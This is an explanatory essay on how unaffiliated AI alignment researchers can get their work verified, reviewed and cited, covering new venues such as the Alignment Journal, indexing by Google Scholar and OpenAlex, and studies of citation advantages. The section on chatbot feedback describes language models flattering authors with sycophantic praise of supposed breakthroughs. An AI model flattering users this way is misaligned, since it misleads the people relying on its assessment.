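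An independent researcher without a budget would struggle to support a claim that a training method makes models less likely to deceive people. A claim that a method reduces the risk of deception or catastrophe needs adversarial testing or an independent replication, plus a red-team report. Under Navaie's fourth principle, authors should commission a hostile replication, which she can't pay for. Under the scoring guide, she could instead publish a package designed for others to attack and show that somebody has used it, but she can't control whether anyone does.

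Withholding material would also be difficult for the administrator. If she found a prompt that reliably makes a model give dangerous advice and wanted to keep it private, the code would require a committee with an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. A lab can assemble such a committee from its contacts. But authors must also disclose any special access that a replicator wouldn't have, and the administrator does better than most lab employees on this requirement because she used a model that anyone can download.

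Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. Without something like this, unaffiliated authors could meet the code for modest claims but would mostly fail it for important ones. That may be the right outcome for readers, who shouldn't rely on an untested safety method from anyone, and it would be unfair only if readers exempted the labs from the code.

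The evidence that the field falls short on independent checking is weaker than Navaie's paper suggests. Navaie scored ten alignment papers himself, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The confidence interval for the share of papers that do so has an upper limit of 27.8%, which he takes as proof that the practice can't be common. But a replication usually appears after the original paper, so the original can't cite it. Anthropic's sparse autoencoder paper was an exception because it was published with an invited replication.

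A separate audit of eight well-known papers scored each principle from 0 to 2. According to the text, independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the paper's table gives averages of 0.75 for work on learning from human preferences and 1 for the single papers on interpretability and robustness. Only the red-teaming group scored 0. Full reporting and uncertainty accounting scored 0 in every group. A second person scored three of the eight papers and mostly agreed with the first scorer, which suggests that the scoring guide is usable. Navaie acknowledges that nobody has tested whether papers with high scores are right more often.

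### When a chatbot calls it a breakthrough

Many people without colleagues now develop their ideas in long conversations with a language model, and some come away believing they have solved a major problem. In 2025 the LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* for them, arguing that even confident authors should check their work because far more people have been fooled this way than have made a real discovery. The post advises them to give their write-up to a current model in a fresh conversation and ask for a careful critical analysis, and to state and test a falsifiable hypothesis.

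An author who asks a model to assess her paper should start a fresh conversation, because models tend towards sycophancy and a long exchange will contain hours of her own framing. She can also present the paper as a stranger's work that she has to referee. She should decide in advance how many times she will ask, since anyone who keeps rewording the question will eventually get a favourable answer.

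In the example of the thousand papers, if a chatbot praises 90% of the good papers and 80% of the rest, its praise raises the chance that a paper is good only from 2% to about 2.2%. Readers learn almost nothing from "verified by" followed by the names of three models, and many will take it as a bad sign.

A model's objections are more useful than its praise, because the author can check them. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave all 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation. According to a summary by the Alignment Journal, survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with an especially large lead in finding technical errors. The reviews were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important, which is what someone claiming a breakthrough wants to know. Only 13.8% of reviewers said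 the AI review had changed their evaluation. Each review cost under a dollar, so an independent author could afford something similar.

Models may judge research better than their flattery of authors suggests. The same summary includes very preliminary results from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public. On a few dozen papers, the strongest models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other. Those models were assessing papers for a neutral party, though, rather than replying to a hopeful author. Models have also improved since, so their assessments may deserve more weight in future.

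The editors of the Alignment Journal don't plan to ban AI-written text. They say that text easily recognised as mostly machine-written currently tends to be low quality, and they will look more closely at a submission if a detector flags it. Riedel, one of the managing editors, wrote in a comment that they expect to reject poor submissions by hand at first, whether or not AI wrote them.

### Nine papers from a conference

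Until recently, researchers had few places to send theoretical alignment work for proper review. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe the distrust behind this. Some academics regard alignment work as sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers regard academia as slow and obsessed with credentials. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel think there is substantial truth in many of these complaints.

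The first issue of the ILIAD proceedings contained nine reviewed workshop papers from a 2024 conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, which drew about 120 people to Berkeley. The organisers were happy with the quality but admitted that the process had taken more than eight months, when they thought it should take two at most. They had assigned each submitting author two papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Readers can assume that a paper in that issue passed some review, but not that a specialist checked its proofs.

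For the second issue, from the 2025 conference, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer per accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper that appears beside the author's abstract. Payments totalled about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies, perhaps because the payment didn't depend on it.

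The reviewer abstracts are the most useful part of the experiment, judging by three that the Alignment Journal has reprinted. In one, an anonymous reviewer calls a result on random neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. In another, Daniel Herrmann warns that a paper's theorems depend on strong assumptions, and that people hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. Readers would have seen none of this in an ordinary acceptance. A reviewer abstract also helps an unknown author, because when a named expert explains what is good in her paper, readers no longer have to guess its quality from her affiliation.

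### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal grew out of the proceedings. Its managing editors are Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who also helped build the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. According to its launch announcement, eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions and may recruit others to handle individual papers. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provides most of the money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund provides some. No large lab is listed as a funder, though one senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind and one adviser works at OpenAI.

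In 2026 the journal began inviting selected authors to submit, and others could email to request an invitation. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It doesn't appear to have announced that opening or published its first article yet.

The editors intend to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One possible formula starts with $100 plus $20 a page and doubles this for an excellent review. It then adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The editors warn that reviewers may quarrel over who counts as excellent, that editors may favour their friends, and that some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money. The editors say they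 will drop the payments if the effects are bad.

Reviewers stay anonymous during review. Under the current plan, the journal will publish their names by default if it accepts the paper, and they can choose whether to sign the reviewer abstract. An author who can't accept the abstract's wording may withdraw the paper, which gives reviewers some reason to be tactful. Authors are not anonymous, because the editors consider it hopeless to hide their identities now that preprints are common and language models can guess who wrote a text. Unknown authors therefore lose the protection that would probably have helped them in the experiment by Huber and colleagues.

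The journal is for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". It will reject without review most tests of how models behave, unless they come with a theoretical advance. The administrator's paper, about one effect in one model, would almost certainly fail at this stage. Someone working alone on the theory of when an agent accepts correction would have a much better chance.

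An author still needs a preprint in a suitable archive. The journal lists arXiv, SSRN, PhilPapers and two others, but not Zenodo. It makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate archive doesn't take, so it could review position papers that arXiv refuses without prior peer review. The journal lists no exception for authors who can't find an endorser, who would have to try one of the other archives or ask the editors.

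Replication is the signal most worth having, but the journal does little to support it so far. According to a reply in the comments on MacKinlay and Riedel's early announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), the journal doesn't yet plan to support replications of experiments because it wants to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. The later scope statement welcomes refutations of published results, but someone who repeats an experiment and gets the same result will probably have to publish it elsewhere.

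### Evaluation without a journal

The Unjournal commissions evaluations of work that is already public, mostly in economics and related fields, and posts them with ratings. It doesn't publish, accept or reject papers, so an author could have an expert assessment to show and still be free to publish in a journal. According to *Global priorities*, its account of its aims, The Unjournal hopes that universities will eventually count such evaluations when they reward researchers, and it expects this to take a long time.

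In The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026), staff considered a faster track for AI governance research and asked whether to cover more technical safety work without duplicating the Alignment Journal. They were also deciding whether to evaluate a post by the philosopher Toby Ord on how well reinforcement learning scales. If they commission reviews of posts like this, authors could get formal criticism of work that never became a paper. The Unjournal would still have to choose which posts to evaluate, and the one it was considering is by a writer who is already well known.

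### New gatekeepers

A journal can make a good unknown author credible, but it can also make people who don't publish in it seem less credible. If grant-makers and employers begin to ask for a paper in the Alignment Journal, its eight senior editors will have a lot of influence over who can work in the field. Alignment is a small field, and Navaie cites an ethnography by Ahmed and others which found that people in it already rely heavily on reputation. Navaie also cites a warning by Williams that deference to high-status people could suppress unusual ideas. An author whose theory is unlike anything the editors work on might have a better chance on a forum, where nobody needs to approve it first.

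MacKinlay and Riedel themselves warn in their announcement that a badly run journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck". They promise to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's response is positive. As further safeguards, later plans let anyone volunteer to review a paper under consideration, give the full board responsibility for hearing appeals, and allow an adviser to act as ombudsman for complaints about the editors.

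A reader suggested in the comments that authors put down a deposit large enough to pay reviewers for rejecting a worthless paper. When an editor worried about how universities would react, the reply was that the journal could require deposits only from independent researchers. Under the formula above, the deposit might be $800 for a 15-page paper and two standard reviews. This would deter people who send out dozens of machine-written papers, but someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a breakthrough would happily pay. Another commenter said that *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fees, seems to manage by having editors reject bad submissions. Relying on editors looks like the better model, at least while the numbers are small.

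The safeguards are sensible, and volunteer reviewers could bring in people the editors don't know. But the promised figures mostly measure speed and satisfaction, and a journal could review quickly, please the authors it accepts and still reject good papers by strangers. To check for this, the editors could send a sample of rejected papers, including some by unaffiliated authors, to new reviewers who don't know the first decision. The editors expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, so a sample of 20 would cost around $60,000.

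## How independent work gets cited

A reader can trust and use the administrator's paper without adding to its citation count. The count goes up only if he cites the paper in a later work of his own and an index such as Google Scholar includes both works.

### How an index counts a citation

A citation index is a database of works and the references between them. It can count a reference only if it has records of both the citing and cited works and enough detail to connect them, such as a correct title or a DOI.

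Suppose ten authors build on the administrator's paper. Three don't cite it, because they have forgotten where they got the idea or prefer to cite a better-known paper on the same effect. Two cite it in forum posts that the index doesn't cover. One links to her LessWrong post instead of the paper, and another gets the title wrong and leaves out the DOI, so the software can't match either reference to her record. The index shows only three citations, although ten authors used her work.

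Every author loses some citations this way, but someone who publishes on forums and in general repositories will probably lose a larger share.

Google Scholar searches the whole web for material that looks scholarly and groups the versions of each work together, as Westin explains in *Google Scholar Indexing for DSpace Repositories*. According to its policy page, Google Scholar covers preprints and technical reports, and citations are an important part of how it ranks search results. A paper with a few early citations therefore becomes easier to find and may collect more.

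arXiv papers normally appear in Google Scholar without any effort from their authors. A paper elsewhere depends on how the site presents it. According to *Google Scholar*, one repository's technical notes, each page needs machine-readable tags with the bibliographic details. The PDF should have its title in large type at the top, the authors on a separate line below, and a list headed "References" or "Bibliography" at the end. Figshare's *google scholar discoverability*, a help page from a repository similar to Zenodo, warns that a cover page can stop Google from recognising a paper at all.

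Figshare manages indexing by item type, so a paper filed as a dataset may not appear in Google Scholar. Zenodo may block search engines from a new author's records. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* suggest the precaution of putting the PDF on a personal website and linking to it from a publications page.

OpenAlex is a free index that researchers often use to count papers in bulk. According to OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus*, it has a core of more than 320 million works and an "expansion" of about 190 million more, mostly datasets and records from a single repository. OpenAlex's *xpac* explains that searches leave out the expansion unless the user asks for it, because its data are generally of lower quality.

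In November 2025, OpenAlex added an expansion set of records, which its default settings exclude. The set includes everything from DataCite, the agency that Zenodo uses to register its DOIs and that OSF uses for its study plans. A paper that was only on Zenodo at the time may therefore be missing from counts made with the default settings. If the author also put the paper on arXiv, OpenAlex should recognise the Zenodo file as another copy of a work it already has.

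OpenAlex began to extract references from PDFs, and to match those without a DOI, only in 2024, according to its *2024 in Review*. The November 2025 rewrite further improved how it recognises references, as Priem announced in *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex* (2025). Older citation counts may be too low for preprints that people cited by title alone.

Semantic Scholar, a free index from the Allen Institute for AI, covers arXiv and extracts references from the text of papers. It may not have a record of a Zenodo or OSF deposit, but an author can check by searching for the exact title.

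### Citations to forum posts

Forum posts are indexed worst, because they usually have no DOI, PDF or bibliographic tags. A user in the EA Forum discussion *google scholar is now listing some ea forum posts* reported that Google Scholar had about 48 links from the whole site, some with the wrong title. Another user suspected that Google had found the posts because academic papers cited them. If so, an unknown author would need to get a first citation before Google Scholar would list the post.

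Posts also supply few of the citations that indexes count. In *Not everything published on the Internet counts in Google Scholar*, a researcher who checked the citations to her own papers found that two-thirds to three-quarters came from journals. Most of the rest came from books, conference papers, working papers and student theses. An alignment researcher could therefore start a long and productive argument on LessWrong that adds almost nothing to their indexed citations.

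A blog post can get a DOI without being published as a paper. Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs, registers DOIs for posts, including the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025). A DOI gives other authors a stable reference to cite and lets software match citations to the post.

Some authors rewrite their posts as papers. Scott Garrabrant wrote a forum post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, and then turned it into an arXiv paper with David Manheim. Manheim counted seven citations in the paper's first year and about 50 after that. He estimated that the extra work took the two of them and their helpers roughly a hundred hours in total. But two other papers he had developed from forum material had no citations in Google's index about a year after he posted them. The Goodhart paper might have been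 cited even if it had stayed a post, since it named problems that people kept running into.

### Company papers and university papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared citations to generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each institution received credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half of the paper and half of the paper's citations.

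| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| **All five companies** | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| University of Washington | 30 | 433 | 13,010 |
| Stanford | 24 | 828 | 19,701 |
| New York University | 17 | 411 | 7,136 |
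| **All six universities** | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

The university total also includes Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Berkeley. Company papers had about 3.6 times as many citations each.

In one of the paper's other tables, the row labelled "All Generative AI" probably leaves out the safety and reliability papers. It lists only 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers. Adding the 255 company and 438 university papers on safety and reliability from the row above gives exactly 1,527 and 3,578. The same addition explains the headline figure of 9,439 papers before the adjustment for authorship.

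Of those 9,439 papers, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability, a category much wider than alignment that also covers bias, privacy and the effects of products on their users. Strauss and colleagues chose these papers with keywords and a language model. Anthropic had the most citations for this work, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each had far more than any university. The universities together wrote more of these papers than the companies, although Google DeepMind published more than any single university. A peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), uses the same sample.

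The averages don't show that working for a company leads to more citations. Microsoft's papers averaged 32 citations, barely more than the University of Washington's 30, while OpenAI's averaged 278. A few famous papers can also change a small group's average a lot. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to leave out OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's average to about 472.

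Company papers may be better on average. Company researchers can also study a new model before outsiders can, and many people will read a paper from OpenAI because it is from OpenAI. A paper that introduces a widely used model or method gets cited by people who use that model or method, whether or not they learned much from the research. Strauss and colleagues point out that citations don't measure originality either, since companies often apply and refine ideas that came from universities.

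Topic explains only part of the citation gap between company and university papers. After adjusting for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had up to about a 9% chance of being among the 1% most cited, compared with no more than about 2% for a university paper. The estimates don't show how much of the remaining gap is due to fame, quality or access.

### Why unknown authors are missing from the samples

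The universities' average of 22 isn't a reliable forecast for an unaffiliated author, because Strauss and colleagues included a paper only if at least one author came from one of the eleven institutions. A paper the administrator wrote alone wouldn't count. If she wrote one with a Stanford professor, Stanford would receive half the credit and her half would be left out of the comparison.

The study also shows that a well-known name helps when an index fails. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website and looked up their citations in Google Scholar. They could do this because they already knew that Anthropic published research, but nobody can do it for an author they have never heard of.

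Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched more widely for safety papers and included small groups such as Timaeus and Palisade Research. But they relied on earlier surveys to find individual authors, and those surveys are more likely to include people whose work has already attracted attention. They acknowledge that their collection may miss discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Leaving out unknown authors can badly distort average citation counts. Suppose 1,000 unaffiliated people each publish one alignment paper. Fifty of them are well known and average 30 citations, while the other 950 average one. The true average is about 2.5, but a sample built from a list of known names would give an average of 30, and readers might conclude that independent researchers are cited fairly often.

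Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's findings also suggest that authors seldom look outside their own field. About 60% of the AI safety papers they checked and 75% of the AI ethics papers never referred to the other field, and most of the rest mentioned it only in passing. Since this happens between two fields with known researchers and overlapping problems, an outsider who invents her own vocabulary and publishes somewhere unfamiliar can expect even less attention. That is a reason to use the standard terms in the title and abstract.

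### Whether posting a preprint brings more citations

The best-known studies of preprints and citations come from biology. In *Releasing a preprint is associated with more attention and citations for the peer-reviewed article* (2019), Fu and Hughey compared papers in 39 journals that had first appeared on bioRxiv, biology's main preprint server, with those that hadn't. Papers with a preprint had 36% more citations on average, after adjustment for factors such as subfield and number of authors.

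Fraser, Momeni and colleagues (2020) found a similar advantage in *The relationship between bioRxiv preprints, citations and altmetrics*, and also found that journal articles directly cited preprints, including some that no journal had published. This is encouraging for authors who may never publish in one.

Neither study shows that posting caused the extra citations, because authors chose which papers to post. Suppose half of all papers are strong and receive 30 citations each, while the other half are weak and receive 10. Authors post half of their strong papers and a fifth of their weak ones, and posting has no effect on citations. The posted papers average about 24 citations and the others about 18, a difference of 37%. Fu and Hughey could adjust for the number of authors, but they had no direct measure of each paper's quality before anyone had read it.

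Making a paper free to read may not lead to more citations. In a trial that Philip Davis reported in *Open access, readership, citations* (2011), publishers made randomly selected journal articles free and kept the others behind a subscription. People downloaded the free articles more often but didn't cite them more over the next three years. Most researchers likely to cite the articles probably already had subscriptions through their universities. An alignment paper that exists only as a preprint is different, since nobody can cite it until the author makes it public.

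Making a paper easier to notice can matter more than making it free. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, used to email a weekly list of its new working papers in a nearly random order, unrelated to their quality. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that the paper at the top of the list got about 30% more views, downloads and citations over two years. This is good evidence that visibility itself brings citations. But moving an unknown researcher's paper to the top of a list might have a smaller effect, because the NBER papers were all by economists in a prestigious network and their readers had already decided to open the email.

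### What a scientist loses by coming second

An independent researcher who spends a year on a result may worry that a lab will publish it first and leave her with nothing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped!*, measured this loss in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. They send each structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which can keep it confidential until the paper appears. Hill and Stein looked for cases where a second team had deposited the same structure before the first team's became public, so the second team had finished its work without seeing the first team's.

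The losing teams were only about 2.5% less likely to publish. They were 18% less likely to get into a leading journal, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. If the winning paper had 50 citations, the losing paper would have about 40, or 44% of the total. Structural biologists who answered a survey had expected a larger penalty.

An alignment researcher who is beaten to a result might fare worse than the structural biologists did. They had laboratories, colleagues and journals that were still willing to publish a second paper on the same protein. It was also easy to see that two teams had solved the same structure, whereas two alignment papers on deception may use different models and definitions. An unaffiliated author whose preprint appears a month after a lab's similar paper has to persuade people that hers is worth reading too. She can best do this by saying in the abstract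 what her paper adds, such as a test on a second model.

Coming first may not be enough to get the credit either, if the other author is famous. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton argued that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of similar value. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who already have receiving more. He drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, some of whom admitted that they received too much credit for joint work. He expected the same when an eminent scientist and an obscure one independently made the same discovery.

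Merton also saw a benefit in this, because scientists can't read everything and a famous name can bring an important result to their attention sooner. Reviewers take the same shortcut when they favour authors they recognise, and it puts outsiders at the same disadvantage. Two papers might report the same effect in March, one from a lab and the other from the administrator. In June, an author citing the effect will probably remember the lab's paper. The next author may copy that reference, and after several more do the same, the lab's paper becomes the standard one to cite without anybody having compared the two.

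Fame may affect citations less than this suggests. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) examined papers that biologists had published before winning a prestigious Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointment. The appointment couldn't have changed the quality of papers already in print, so any rise in citations compared with similar papers had to come from status. Citations rose only slightly and briefly. However, the winners were already successful scientists, and the boost was larger for those with less standing. Going from complete obscurity to being a recognised name could matter much more, but the study couldn't measure that.

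### Whether a DOI, a registration or a ledger helps

None of these studies tests whether a DOI, a preregistration or a priority ledger raises citations by itself. Each could plausibly help a little at a different step.

A DOI helps software match a reference to the right record. It may also reassure an author who would be embarrassed to cite a bare web address. But it doesn't bring the paper readers, and if the record is in OpenAlex's expansion, many counts will still omit it.

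Preregistration can make readers more confident in a result, and they may then prefer it to a similar result that wasn't preregistered. This only works if they find the paper and notice the registration. Preregistration could even lower an author's citations by stopping them from reporting an exciting but false result, though that would benefit everyone else.

A ledger of dated claims seems least likely to help, because people usually search by subject and few will read through a stranger's list. It may help an author who asks a lab for a citation, since she can point to the exact sentence and its date, but that might bring her one citation from that lab. A ledger could also put readers off if it looks like preparation for a quarrel.

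Some evidence comes from the related practice of depositing data. Piwowar and Vision (2013), in *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage*, found that studies of gene activity with public data had about 9% more citations than similar studies without it. Some of these citations came from people who had used the data. Adding a DOI to a paper that people could already read doesn't give them a similar new reason to cite it. Careful authors may also be more likely to share their data, which weakens the comparison.

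### A trial that would answer the question

A comparison of papers with and without a DOI would mostly reflect differences between their authors. Assigning DOIs at random would be a better test.

Suppose 580 unaffiliated authors each have a finished, unpublished paper. The organisers put all the papers on one public website, with the same layout and the same tags for search engines. They toss a coin for each paper to decide whether it gets a DOI, and toss it again to decide whether its main claim goes into a public ledger. About 145 papers end up with both, 145 with neither, 145 with only a DOI and 145 with only a ledger entry. All the authors agree to the demanding condition that they won't post their papers elsewhere for three years.

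After three years, assistants who don't know which treatment each paper received search journals, preprints and forums for citations of it, excluding the author's own. They also record its citation counts in Google Scholar and OpenAlex. If a DOI raised the counts in the indexes but not the number the assistants found, it would have helped software recognise citations without bringing any new ones.

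Many of the papers will have no citations, and one or two may have hundreds, so the average could depend on a couple of papers. The organisers would do better to compare the share of papers in each group that someone else has cited at least once. If that share were 20% for papers without a DOI and 30% for papers with one, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would require almost 2,200 papers.

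Alignment has too few unaffiliated authors for this. The 2022 attempt to count them found about 80, even including academics and fellows. The organisers would have to recruit from other parts of computer science and hope that the result also applied to alignment.

Preregistration needs a separate trial because it must happen before the experiment. The organisers would recruit authors with planned studies, ask a random half to register theirs, and follow everyone, including those who never finished. If they counted only finished papers and registration discouraged weaker authors from finishing, registration would look more helpful than it was.

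The editor of a newsletter on AI safety papers could test more simply whether visibility helps unknown authors. Each week she would pick two papers by people she had never heard of, both good enough to include, and toss a coin to decide which to list. After two years she would have about 100 papers in each group, enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 38% in the share with an outside citation, but probably not a smaller rise. If she didn't want to leave out any deserving paper, she could list them all in random order, as the NBER more or less did by accident.
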